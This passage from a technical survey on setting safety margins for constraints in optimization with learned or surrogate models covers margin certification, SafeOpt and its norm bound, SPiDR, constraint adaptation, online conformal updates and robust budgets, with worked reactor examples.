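For the formula, the 99% quantile was enough, but it made the objective 20% to 26% worse than at 90%. For the neural network, the objective was 3% to 12% worse, and coverage of the returned decisions still fell short of the target. The formula's coverage jumped from at most 80% to 100% in the last step, so an engineer cannot extrapolate from one quantile to the next. In the reactor with the hot spot, by contrast, a 95% margin of 3.6 K would have been enough.

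### Certifying a margin on returned decisions

The remedy that Thind and colleagues propose, selected-risk calibration, measures the violation rate on returned decisions directly. It suits an engineer who will use one model for many problems, with varying prices or demands, and can check the true constraint for a sample of them beforehand. For a given cost in performance, the engineer does the following:

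1. Choose several shapes for the margin. Thind and colleagues used five, ranging from a constant to one proportional to the estimated local error.
2. Scale each margin until it worsens the objective by the chosen amount on average.
3. Solve 300 problems with each margin, check the true constraint at every returned decision, and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
4. Fix that margin, solve 300 fresh problems with it, and count the violations. A problem for which the solver finds no solution counts as one.
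5. Certify the margin for a target violation rate of 12% if there are at most 19 violations, and reject it otherwise.

The fresh problems are necessary because the margin selected in step 3 may have performed best partly by luck, an example of the optimizer's curse.

A margin with a true violation rate of 12% would produce 36 violations on average. Thind and colleagues set the threshold at 19 because they tested 40 margins and wanted at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of them, which leaves 0.125% for each. An engineer testing a single margin at the 5% level could accept 26 violations. The strict threshold also rejects many adequate margins. One with a true violation rate of 8% would fail about five times in six.

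Of the 40 margins, 28 passed certification. Thind and colleagues then tested 30 of the 40 on another 200 problems each. Of these, the 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. They also repeated the certification with new problems and got the same result for 39 of the 40 margins. The exception had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second.

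A larger margin did not reliably help. In one methane run, the cheapest of three margins led to 59 violations in 300 problems and the most expensive led to 48. In another, the three margins led to 55, 51 and 0 violations. The best shape for the margin depended on the system. A constant margin was best or tied for best in 22 of 24 cases on the methane reactor, but in none of 16 on the Williams–Otto plant.

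#### Fitting the margin to returned decisions

The certificate is valid for any margin that the engineer fixes before the final test, so the engineer can use data from returned decisions to set the margin too. Thind and colleagues fitted a margin to the model's errors at returned decisions, points near the boundary and random held-out points. They compared it with other methods, and the table gives the violation rates when every method gave up as much performance as C-MICL.

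| Margin | Methane | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, with its error estimate retrained on the extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Conformal margin plus a constant | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Conformal margin with a different local scaling | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| Fitted to errors at returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The fitted margin had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons across all cost levels and baselines. In the second row, C-MICL improved greatly with the same data, so much of the gain on the methane reactor came from having data in the right place. On the Hanoi network, where the model was much more accurate, a simple local scaling did slightly better than the fitted margin. At a quarter of the cost, the fitted margin still led to violations in 42% of methane problems, so the final test would have rejected it.

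#### What the certificate requires

One certificate took 1,800 checks of the true constraint, 1,500 to choose among five shapes and 300 for the final test. If each check is a one-hour simulation, that is 75 days of computing. An engineer who settles on a margin in advance needs only the final 300 checks. If there is time to check each decision before using it, doing so is better than certifying a margin.

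The certificate also applies only to problems like those in the test. If 5% of future problems are of a new kind, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate rises from 12% to as much as 17%. An average over several kinds of problem can also hide one that fails often. With five equally common kinds, an overall failure rate of 12% could mean 60% in one kind and none in the others. If the problems drift over time, the engineer can update the margin after each miss.

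A different solver, or the same one with fewer starting points, may return different decisions, so it needs a new certificate. The true constraint in these experiments was simulated, so the certificate, like a simulated back-off, does not cover the simulator's error.

### Raising a model's bias until the true constraint holds

For a single design problem, the engineer can check the returned design, raise the margin if the design fails, and solve again. Luneau (2024), in *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method*, does this with a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the results of a slow simulation. A surrogate is conservative if it never underestimates the constraint. Luneau makes the surrogate more conservative by adding a constant bias to its training data. An algorithm chooses the bias so that the surrogate overestimates the constraint at random points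 with a chosen probability.

Luneau tested the method on a square plate made of two materials. The task was to use as little of the first material as possible while keeping the plate's thermal energy at or below 1.35. The problem has 512 variables, but the surrogate for the energy was a straight line in a single combination of them, fitted to 50 samples. Because the surrogate is a straight line, the bias has the same effect as a constant margin.

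| Bias | Volume of the first material | Excess over the energy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constraint, no surrogate | 1.598 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.226 | 10.25% |
| 0.071 | 1.528 | 4.12% |
| 0.093 | 1.631 | 2.62% |
| 0.117 | 1.752 | 0.19% |
| 0.139 | 1.867 | 0% |

Without a bias, the design used less material than the best design found with the exact constraint, which suggests that it broke the limit. With a bias of 0.093, it used more material than that best design and still broke the limit. The first safe design used 17% more.

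The target probabilities for the four biases ranged from 99.9% to 99.9999%, yet the first three designs broke the limit. Fifty samples are too few to estimate such probabilities, which also apply to random points rather than the points the optimizer returns. In practice, the target probability was an adjustable setting, and only checking the exact constraint showed when to stop raising it.

The engineer can also use that check to estimate how large the bias must be. The first design exceeded the limit by 10.25% of 1.35, or 0.138. If the model constraint was active, this excess is the surrogate's error at that design. The bias that finally worked was 0.139. This estimate depends on the error staying about the same as the design changes, so the engineer has to check the new design too.

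The method can also fail to find any design. If the constraint varies a lot in ways that the simplified surrogate leaves out, the necessary bias may be so large that no design satisfies the biased constraint, and the engineer then needs a better surrogate.

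## Setting a margin when no error bound can be trusted

A margin has to be at least as large as the residual at the returned decision, r(x*). An engineer who knew that residual could add it to the model constraint to correct the model, and would not need a margin. Tube-based controllers instead set the margin from a bound on the error, and calibration on returned decisions sets it from hundreds of checks of the true constraint. Sometimes the engineer has neither the bound nor the checks, for example because a robot's policy has never run outside a simulator, or because the only way to check a set point is to run the plant at it.

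Without a trustworthy error bound, the engineer has to use something observable in place of the residual, such as disagreement among several models, the distance from a decision known to be safe, or the model's error in the last batch. Each substitute relies on an assumption that links it to the residual, so the margin is reliable only if that assumption holds.

### Disagreement among simulators

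Robot engineers often train a policy in many simulators at once, each with different values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength. This is domain randomization. It makes a policy less sensitive to any one of those values, but the average cost over the simulators can still be lower than the real cost. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the difference:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [qL/(1 − q)] × average mismatch.

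The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real next states, or between their probability distributions if the transitions are random. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states, and q is a number below 1 that makes later costs count less. With q = 0.99 and L = 1, a mismatch of 0.01 at every step can add almost 1 to the total cost.

If the engineer knew the mismatch in each state, adding it to the cost there, multiplied by the same factor, would guarantee that the trained policy met the real limit. But measuring the mismatch takes data from the real system. SPiDR therefore uses a quantity that the simulators can supply:

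training cost = cost + weight × variance of the predicted next states.

At each training step, several simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds the variances. Training then steers the policy away from states where the sum is large. In a test with a pole hinged to a cart, the variance was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference in motor strength can determine which way it falls.

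As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the Go1 had to follow speed commands without moving its joints too close to the ends of their range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both robots. SPiDR's policies met the limits on both. They also completed every trial on the Go1 without falling. Policies from RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in only 12% of trials, though the comparison is not quite fair because RAMU trained in a single simulator.

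The researchers also trained policies in one set of simulators and tested them in others that differed in ways the training had not covered. SPiDR met the limits on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator each failed to do so on at least one. In one task, the training simulators used a simple car model and the test added tyre forces and a detailed motor, and only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

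Two simpler remedies failed. Widening the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe on the simulated car. Lowering the cost limit during training reduced the real car's cost, but even with a training limit of zero the car exceeded its true limit, because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the training limit. Lowering the limit also tightens the constraint by the same amount for every policy, whereas SPiDR's penalty is small for policies that stay where the simulators' predictions are similar.

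#### How to set the weight

The safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term, so choosing the weight still depends on the unknown error. As and colleagues first choose a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. They then start on the real system with the largest weight and lower it until the real cost is close to the limit. They argue that the first policy is safe if the starting weight is large enough, and that an engineer who knows the simulator can judge whether it is. This procedure is reasonable, but it relies on the engineer's judgment in place of an error bound.

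In all six simulated tasks, the penalty was larger than the actual gap in cost, though only just for a walking humanoid. A weight that works for one set of simulators may not work for another. For example, if the engineer narrows the range of parameters so that the predictions spread half as widely, the variance falls to a quarter, even though the real error may not have changed.

#### Errors that all the simulators share

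Suppose five simulators of the reactor differ in cooling strength, but all model the tank as perfectly mixed. At a set point of 420 K, they predict hottest spots of 419.8, 419.9, 420.0, 420.1 and 420.2 K, so the variance is 0.02 K². The real hottest spot is at 424 K. Correcting the shared error would add about 4 K to all five predictions and leave the variance unchanged.

The theory contains this gap explicitly. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

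mismatch ≤ C₁ × variance + C₂ε + terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows,

where ε measures how far the real system can be from the simulators taken together. They call the ε term irreducible. The proof also requires the predictions to have some minimum spread, and C₁ grows in inverse proportion to it. If the simulators nearly agree, the theorem therefore needs a very large weight.

One of their examples shows how an error shared by all the simulators causes a violation. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that gives reward but incurs cost. In every simulator, the higher-reward action leads to that state with a probability of, say, 0.6, and the other action with a probability of 0.5. The real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, and the cost limit allows a probability of at most 0.6. A policy trained by domain randomization takes the higher-reward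 action and exceeds the limit, although the probabilities in every simulator are off by only 0.1.

The example that As and colleagues use against ordinary domain randomization also shows a weakness in using the variance as a penalty. If the two possible next states are one unit apart, the variance is 0.24 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one, so the penalty is slightly larger for the safe action. The variance here measures the randomness of the outcome, not the error in the simulators.

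### Exploring outward from a known safe point

An engineer who can run trials on the real system and has one decision known to be safe can approach the limit in small steps. LB-SGD did this with a barrier and a bound on curvature. SafeOpt (2015) does it with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. The original version required performance itself to stay above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to safety constraints separate from performance, which the reactor requires.

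The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For every set point, it gives an estimate μ of the true slack and a standard deviation σ, which is small near previous trials and large far from them. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the slack at every set point, from μ − βσ to μ + βσ.
2. It adds a set point to the safe set if a point already in the set has enough slack to cover the distance between them. The lower end of the interval at the old point, minus L times the distance, must be at least zero. Here L bounds how fast the slack can change.
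3. Within the safe set, it picks out the points that could be optimal and the points near the edge that could enlarge the set.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval and updates the model.

Suppose the engineer knows that 410 K is a safe set point. The true slack there is 8 K, and the interval extends 1 K on either side, so its lower end is at 7 K. If the hottest spot warms by at most 1.5 K for each 1 K rise in the set point, every set point up to 410 + 7/1.5 ≈ 414.7 K is safe. The slack measured in a trial at 414.7 K is 2.4 K, which extends the safe set to 415.6 K. The steps keep shrinking, and the search ends near 415.8 K, where the true slack equals the interval's half-width of 1 K. The margin in SafeOpt is therefore this half-width, βσ.

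The bound L matters as much as the interval. An engineer who took L from the perfectly mixed model would set it to 1 K per kelvin. SafeOpt could then try 417 K straight after 410 K, and the hottest spot would reach 420.4 K.

#### The norm that users have to guess

How large must β be? The proof of safety uses

β = B + a term for measurement noise,

where B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function. The norm measures how large and how irregular a function is relative to the kernel, the part of the Gaussian process that sets how closely values at neighbouring points should agree. With a correct B, the guarantee is strong. It holds with high probability even if an adversary chose the function.

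The norm is hard to determine because it depends on the whole function, including the parts nobody has measured. If the function is a single bump, 4 K high, with exactly the shape of the kernel, its norm is 4. Adding a second bump of the same height far from the first raises the norm to √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7, but no measurement near the first bump would reveal the second.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead of a valid β, often a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. To find out whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. They drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each function and computed the intervals with β = 2. On average, the function left its interval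 at one or more points in 27% of the sets, though this rate varied widely between functions.

SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe point in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one such function, again with β = 2. An engineer cannot fix this by adjusting β until the violations stop, because SafeOpt is meant to avoid violations from the first trial.

A valid formula for β restores the guarantee only if B is right. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting B too high makes the search overly cautious, while setting it too low can lead to unsafe trials. Even a kernel of the right type can invalidate the guarantee if its length scale, the distance over which values stay similar, does not suit the function.

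#### Replacing or estimating the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that decides which points are safe using only the Lipschitz bound L and a bound on the measurement noise. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe points, but an error in that model can only slow the search. In their tests on several types of function, LoSBO also performed better than existing methods.

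L is easier to choose than a norm because it has a physical meaning. A process engineer may have good reasons to believe that the hottest spot warms by at most 1.5 K per kelvin, but hardly anyone has similar grounds for bounding a norm. The bound on L can still be wrong near runaway, where an error is most dangerous. The reaction temperature responds more steeply to the set point there, so a slope measured at moderate temperatures is too low. Fiedler and colleagues also warn against estimating L during the search, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

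Other researchers have kept the norm but tried to estimate it, as PACSBO does from the data as the search proceeds. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Fiedler and colleagues, argues that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice if it depends on a numerical bound on the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) then went further than PACSBO by deliberately overestimating the norm and proving that the whole algorithm is safe. The proof is an advance, but the example with two bumps shows its limits. Any estimate of the norm from data depends on an assumption about the unmeasured part of the range, and an engineer would have to judge whether that assumption is easier to defend than a slope.

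### Feeding the measured residual back

A plant that runs for a long time under similar conditions offers a more direct substitute for the residual, namely its last measured value. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2007), in *Real-Time Optimization of Continuous Processes via Constraints Adaptation*, study this method, which leaves the model alone and corrects only the constraints. In each cycle, the engineer does the following:

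1. Solve the optimization problem with the current margin, mₖ.
2. Run the plant at the returned decision, xₖ, until it settles, and measure the constrained quantity.
3. Subtract the model's prediction to get the residual, r(xₖ).
4. Set the next margin to mₖ₊₁ = (1 − b)mₖ + b·r(xₖ), where b is a number between 0 and 1.

With b = 1, the new margin is the last residual, and a smaller b changes the margin more gradually. If the margin converges, it equals the residual at the final decision, so the true constraint holds there however poor the model is.

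But the true constraint may not hold on the way there. The table shows the hottest spot in the reactor's first four batches, assuming throughout that the residual is (x − 400)/5.

| Batch | Start at m = 0, b = 1 | Start at m = 0, b = 0.5 | Start at m = 6, b = 1 | Start at m = 6, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424.00 K | 424.00 K | 416.80 K | 416.80 K |
| 2 | 419.20 K | 421.60 K | 420.64 K | 418.72 K |
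| 3 | 420.16 K | 420.64 K | 419.87 K | 419.49 K |
| 4 | 419.97 K | 420.26 K | 420.03 K | 419.80 K |

Only the last column shows no violations. Avoiding them takes both a cautious initial margin and gradual changes to it. Gradual change alone makes the violations worse, because a margin that starts too small stays too small for longer. Marchetti and colleagues recognize that the limits may be violated on the way to the solution, and suggest starting with back-offs. They leave the conditions for convergence to later work. Without the filter, the margin converges in this example only because the residual changes by less than 1 K for each 1 K change in the set point.

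All four columns approach 420 K, where the true slack is zero, so the engineer has to add a further margin for noise and changes in the plant.

Marchetti and colleagues did so in a simulated reactor with heat release limited to 1,000,000 J/h. The measurements had a noise level of 1,800 J/h, and a back-off of 10,000 J/h kept the true value within the limit. Starting with a margin of 150,000 J/h, the method got within the noise in two cycles. In noise-free tests, the final performance was within 0.6% of the best possible, even when the real reaction ran at a fifth of the modeled speed. However, in both runs that they followed cycle by cycle, the model erred on the safe side by overestimating the heat, so these runs provide little evidence of how the method performs when the model initially underestimates it.

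### Margins that grow with recent prediction errors

A racing car never settles, so its controller cannot wait for a steady measurement. It can compare each predicted position with the position a moment later and widen the margin when the difference is large. Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, use the rule

m = m₀ + γr,

where m is the distance that the controller keeps from the edge of the track, m₀ is a fixed part, r is the estimated mismatch in position, and γ is a fixed gain. The rule assumes that recent errors are a good guide to the next ones. That can fail at the entrance to a sharp corner, because the tyres come close to their limit there after behaving predictably on the straight.

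For 1:43 scale cars on a track about 46 cm wide, Ali and colleagues set m₀ to 10 cm and γ to 0.02, and cap r at 35 cm. The adaptive part can therefore add at most 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 cm. If a prediction is wrong by 20 cm, the margin grows by 4 mm, so it is almost entirely fixed. Multiplying γ by the largest permitted r shows how much any rule of this form can adapt.

In simulation, the controller with this margin was slower than an ordinary predictive controller and no more reliable. With the best of three learned car models, both controllers completed all 11 runs at different noise levels. With that model and moderate noise, the controller with the margin took 6.80 seconds for a lap, compared with 5.92 for the ordinary controller. With the least accurate model, it failed in 8 of 11 runs, while the ordinary controller failed in 2. The controllers differed in other ways, so the margin may not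 explain these results.

The test was also a mild one for model error, because the main experiments used the same learned model for the controller's predictions and for the simulated car. The only mismatch came from the noise, delays and parameter changes that Ali and colleagues added, so these experiments did not test the effect of anything the model had failed to learn.

### Adjusting the margin after each success or miss

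Online conformal prediction adjusts a margin using even less information. After each decision, the engineer only has to record whether the margin covered the residual. A miss raises the margin and a success lowers it slightly:

- after a miss, add s(1 − α);
- after a success, subtract sα.

Here α is the target share of misses and s is the step size. With a step of 0.1 K and a target of 5%, each miss adds 0.095 K to the margin and each success removes 0.005 K, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

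The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After K decisions,

share of misses = α + (final margin − starting margin)/(sK).

If the margin stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks toward zero. For example, if the reactor's margin stays between 0 and 10 K, the share of misses over 10,000 batches is at most 6%. The argument requires no assumptions about the model or the error distribution, and it still holds if the plant changes over time.

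*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies online conformal prediction to safe exploration. It notes that B is hard to set in practice and that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee for an arbitrary fixed B. It aims to keep the share of violations at or below a target, rather than to avoid all violations.

The rule raises the margin only after a violation, so it is unsuitable where the harm is irreversible. If the margin started at zero, the reactor would overheat in each of the first 36 batches before the margin reached the necessary 3⅓ K. A step of 2 K would reduce these 36 batches to two, but the margin would then swing between about 3.3 and 5.2 K, and output would be lower.

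The violations also never stop. Once the margin is large enough, each successful batch lowers it until another batch overheats. About one batch in twenty therefore continues to overheat, even though a constant margin of 3⅓ K would prevent every violation. With the small step, these later violations are less than 0.01 K. They could be much larger if the residual varied from batch to batch, because the rule, like a chance constraint, does not account for the size of a violation.

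An engineer can make the rule safer by applying it to a warning level below the limit. If a miss is defined as the hottest spot exceeding 415 K, the rule holds the share of batches above 415 K at about 5%, and most of the misses it responds to are harmless. But the 5 K between the warning level and the limit is then an ordinary fixed margin, and the engineer again needs a reason to believe it is large enough.

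### Budgets for violations

Some limits protect equipment from wear, so a small, short violation does little damage but a large one can destroy the equipment. For such limits, *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives the search a budget for violations. The engineer chooses the total budget, B, and a function that converts the size of a violation into a cost, for example by squaring it. Before each trial, the algorithm considers only decisions whose violation cost will, with high probability, be no more than a set fraction of the remaining budget. Among these, it picks the one with the best prospect of improving performance within the limits. After the trial, it subtracts the actual violation cost from the budget, and it stops if the budget falls below zero.

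With a squared cost, a budget of 10 allows ten violations of 1 K or one of about 3.2 K. For the search to stay within the budget with 95% probability over 20 trials, each trial can have at most a 0.26% chance of exceeding it.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a detailed simulation of an air-conditioning system. They tuned a valve and two fans to save power while keeping the refrigerant that leaves the compressor below 331 K. With a violation budget of 10, the search stayed within the budget and, in 20 steps, cut power use by about 9% from that of the best safe starting point. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization, which does not limit violations during the search, exceeded the same budget more than tenfold. A SafeOpt-style search improved much more slowly, partly because it used trials to enlarge the safe set in directions that did not help.

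The guarantee relies on the Gaussian process giving correct probabilities. If the model is overconfident, the true chance that a trial exceeds the budget can be much higher than the stated 0.26%, as in the experiments with β = 2. The search stops after the first trial that exceeds the budget, which limits the number of such surprises but not the size of that last violation. An engineer should therefore use a violation budget only if a separate safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, prevents violations that would cause lasting damage.

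| Method | What it uses in place of the residual | Data it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Variance among simulators, times a weight | Simulators with plausible parameters, and real trials to refine the weight | Errors that all the simulators share |
| SafeOpt | Half-width of a confidence interval, βσ | A safe starting point and a measurement from each trial | A norm bound that is too low |
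| LoSBO | Distance from a tested point, times the steepest possible slope | As for SafeOpt, and a bound on the noise | A slope that steepens near the limit |
| Constraint adaptation | The last measured residuals | A settled measurement in each cycle | Violations before convergence, and no slack afterwards |
| Mismatch-scaled racing margin | Recent prediction error, times a gain | A position estimate at every step | Conditions that differ from the last few moments |
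| Online conformal updates | The record of misses and successes | The outcome of every decision | The size of a miss, and all harm before the margin has grown |
| Violation budget (VABO) | The predicted probability of a costly violation | A safe starting point, measured violations and a cost for each size of violation | An overconfident model |

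## What a margin costs and how much of it is worth buying

Most of the methods described so far leave the engineer to choose a number, such as a violation probability, a weight or a starting margin. More caution usually means fewer violations and worse performance, so the engineer has to know how much performance is lost with each unit of margin and how much damage it prevents.

### Why the first units of margin are the cheapest

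A small margin m on an active constraint lowers the best attainable performance by about λ·m, which in the reactor is 2 kg for each kelvin of margin.

In a convex problem, the cost can be higher than λ·m but not lower, as with a lowered cost limit. The proof uses strong duality, a condition that convex problems usually meet, according to Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*. Let x₀ be the best decision without a margin. Strong duality implies that every decision x that meets the other limits satisfies

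f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + λĝ(x).

A decision in the tightened set has ĝ(x) ≤ −m, so its performance is at most f(x₀) − λm.

The loss grows faster once the optimizer runs out of ways to compensate. Suppose the reactor's operator can also add catalyst, as far as the cooling allows. Each kelvin of margin reduces output by 5 kg but frees enough cooling for one more dose of catalyst, which restores 3 kg. The net loss is 2 kg per kelvin, so λ is the same as before. If the batch can take only five more doses, the catalyst limit becomes active at a margin of 5 K, and every further kelvin reduces output by the full 5 kg. The total loss at a margin of 8 K is then 25 kg, while the estimate λ·m is 16 kg.

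MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis* describes how the best objective value of a linear program depends on a constraint's bound. The relationship is a piecewise linear, convex function whose slope is the shadow price. An engineer can trace the curve by solving the problem at several margins.

In a nonconvex problem, the loss can also be smaller than λ·m, because the optimizer can switch to a different solution. If a second recipe at 400 K yielded 4 kg less than the one at 420 K, a margin of up to 20 K would reduce the yield by at most 4 kg.

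Roos and den Hertog traced such curves for NETLIB problems with data errors of up to 1%. They measured protection by the expected total violation under the least favourable error distribution. In a problem called greenbea, removing the first 90% of this violation worsened the objective by about 0.2%, and removing the last 10% worsened it by another 4.9%. Removing the first half of the violation usually worsened the objective very little, though there were exceptions such as wood1p, where removing each half worsened it by about 1.3%.

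### The best margin when damage grows with the violation

Suppose each unit of violation does damage worth C, in the same unit as performance. The engineer then wants the margin that minimizes

λ·m + C·E[max(r − m, 0)],

where E denotes the average over the possible residuals r. Widening the margin by a small amount always costs λ per unit. It saves C per unit only when the residual exceeds m. The two balance when

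P(r > m) = λ/C.

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing the demand.

If a kelvin of overheating does as much damage as losing 200 kg of product, then C is 100 times λ and the best violation rate is 1%. For a normally distributed error, that rate requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or 4.7 K with the σ of 2 K assumed earlier.

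| Margin | Violation rate | Output lost per batch | Expected damage per batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 50% | 0 kg | 160 kg | 160 kg |
| 3.3 K | 5% | 6.6 kg | 8.4 kg | 15 kg |
| 4.7 K | 1% | 9.3 kg | 1.4 kg | 11 kg |
| 6.2 K | 0.1% | 12.4 kg | 0.1 kg | 12 kg |

A margin that is 1.5 K too large adds about 2 kg to the total, and one that is 1.4 K too small adds about 4 kg. An engineer who is unsure of σ or C should therefore err on the large side.

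Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* presents a technique that finds a quantile and minimizes the average loss beyond it at the same time. The margin problem has the same form, so its lowest total equals λ times the average residual in the worst λ/C of cases. In the reactor, the worst 1% of residuals average 5.3 K, which gives the total of 10.7 kg.

If the slope of the cost curve changes, λ has to be the slope at the chosen margin. Suppose σ were 3 K in the version with catalyst. A slope of 2 kg per kelvin would give a margin of 7.0 K, but beyond 5 K the slope is 5 kg per kelvin. The best violation rate is therefore 5/200 = 2.5%, and the best margin is 5.9 K.

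### Fixed losses and damage without a price

Some violations cost the same whatever their size, for example because the operator has to discard the batch. With a fixed loss L, the engineer minimizes λ·m + L·P(r > m), and the best margin satisfies

λ = L × (probability density of the residual at m).

If discarding a batch loses 1,000 kg of product, the best margin is 6.1 K, which gives a violation rate of 0.12%. Doubling σ to 4 K raises the best margin to 11.2 K and the violation rate to 0.26%. If the damage were proportional to the size of the violation, the best rate would stay at λ/C regardless of σ. If discarding a batch loses less than about 10 kg, the equation has no solution, and a margin loses more product than it saves.

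Neither formula is much help when a violation could destroy the plant. If the error is normal, the best margin is 7.4 K when C is 10,000 times λ and 9.5 K when C is a million times λ, so a hundredfold disagreement about the damage changes the margin by only about 2 K. But this result depends on the shape of the error's tail at probabilities near one in a million, and no plant has run enough batches to check it.

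Using an average also only makes sense if later batches can make up for a loss, which is impossible if the loss destroys the plant. Some damage, such as a death, has no price that the people affected would agree on. When breaking a limit could cause either kind of harm, a bound on the error is a better basis for the margin.

The formula can still be used in reverse to find the C that a margin implies, since a margin with a violation rate of p is the best choice only if C = λ/p. Accepting a rate of 0.1% in the reactor therefore means treating a kelvin of overheating as equal to a loss of 2,000 kg of product. If the people responsible for the plant consider that figure far too low, the margin is too small.

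### Protecting against only some of the errors

The interval margin for a linear constraint covers the case where every uncertain coefficient takes its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) let the engineer set a budget, Γ, for how many coefficients may do so. The margin is the sum of the Γ largest terms δⱼ|xⱼ|. It grows from zero when Γ = 0 to the full interval margin when Γ equals the number of uncertain coefficients. With Γ = 2.5, the margin is the sum of the two largest terms and half of the third largest.

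The optimizer does not have to search through combinations of coefficients. For any z ≥ 0, the sum of the Γ largest terms is at most

Γz + Σ max(δⱼ|xⱼ| − z, 0),

with equality for the best z. The optimizer can treat z as one more variable, so a linear program stays linear. This also makes the method practical for problems with yes-or-no decisions, where the square root in an ellipsoidal margin would be a nuisance.

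If at most Γ coefficients deviate, the constraint is certain to hold. If more deviate, it can fail, but only rarely when the errors are independent and symmetric. For n uncertain coefficients, Bertsimas and Sim prove that the violation probability is at most

exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

They also derive a sharper bound, close to the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. The budget therefore has to grow only with the square root of n:

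| Uncertain coefficients | Budget for a violation probability below 1% | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

#### Loading 200 goods

Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget on a knapsack problem, in which the optimizer picks the most valuable load that a vehicle can carry. They used 200 goods, with nominal weights from 20 to 29 and values from 16 to 77, and a capacity of 4,000. Each true weight could differ from the nominal one by up to 10%.

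| Budget | Bound on the probability of overload | Value of the load | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No protection | 5,592 | 0% |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Full protection | 0% | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Each unit of budget lowers the value by about the same amount, between 2 and 3 units, while the probability of violating the constraint falls faster and faster. Reducing that probability from 0.57% to 0.0018% lowers the value by less than 1%. For linear programs, Bertsimas and Sim show that one more unit of budget lowers the value by the constraint's multiplier times the margin that the unit adds, which matches the λ·m estimate.

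The low risk of overloading depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the goods get wet and all become heavier by the same percentage. With a budget of 36.8, the margin is at most 36.8 × 2.9 ≈ 107, so a load that fills the rest of the capacity becomes too heavy once the common error exceeds about 2.7%. If that error is uniformly distributed between −10% and +10%, the vehicle is overloaded more than a third of the time instead of 0.57%. Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for correlated data, in which the budget counts the underlying causes instead of the coefficients. With a single cause, a budget of one covers it completely, and limiting the budget no longer gives strong protection with a small margin.

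#### When a budget saves little

PILOT4, the linear program with the fragile constraint 372, has at most 29 uncertain coefficients in any constraint. When Bertsimas and Sim let these coefficients err by up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%. Accepting a 16% probability of violation for each constraint still worsened it by 6.5%, because there are too few coefficients for their errors to offset each other much. In constraint 372, one term dominates, so even a budget of one would give more than half of the full margin at the original solution.

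Too large a budget can also make the solution worse. In a portfolio of 150 stocks, budgets between 17 and 41 spread the money over all the stocks. Above 41, the optimizer put everything into the stock with the best worst-case return, because diversification doesn't help if every stock can have its worst return at once. Raising the budget from 40 to 45 lowered the expected return from 16.8% to 15.0% and nearly doubled its standard deviation. The lowest return in 10,000 simulations rose only from 12.5% to 12.7%.

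### The antenna and the truss

A margin can reduce performance very little if the problem has other solutions that perform almost as well and are much less sensitive to error. The 40-ring antenna described earlier is an extreme example. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski minimized its sidelobe level, the strongest response to signals from angles between 0° and 70°, while requiring a response between 0.9 and 1 from 77° to 90°. The table gives the sidelobe levels of the nominal design and of the two designs with margins for 0.1% errors.

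| Design | Exact weights | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal margin | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
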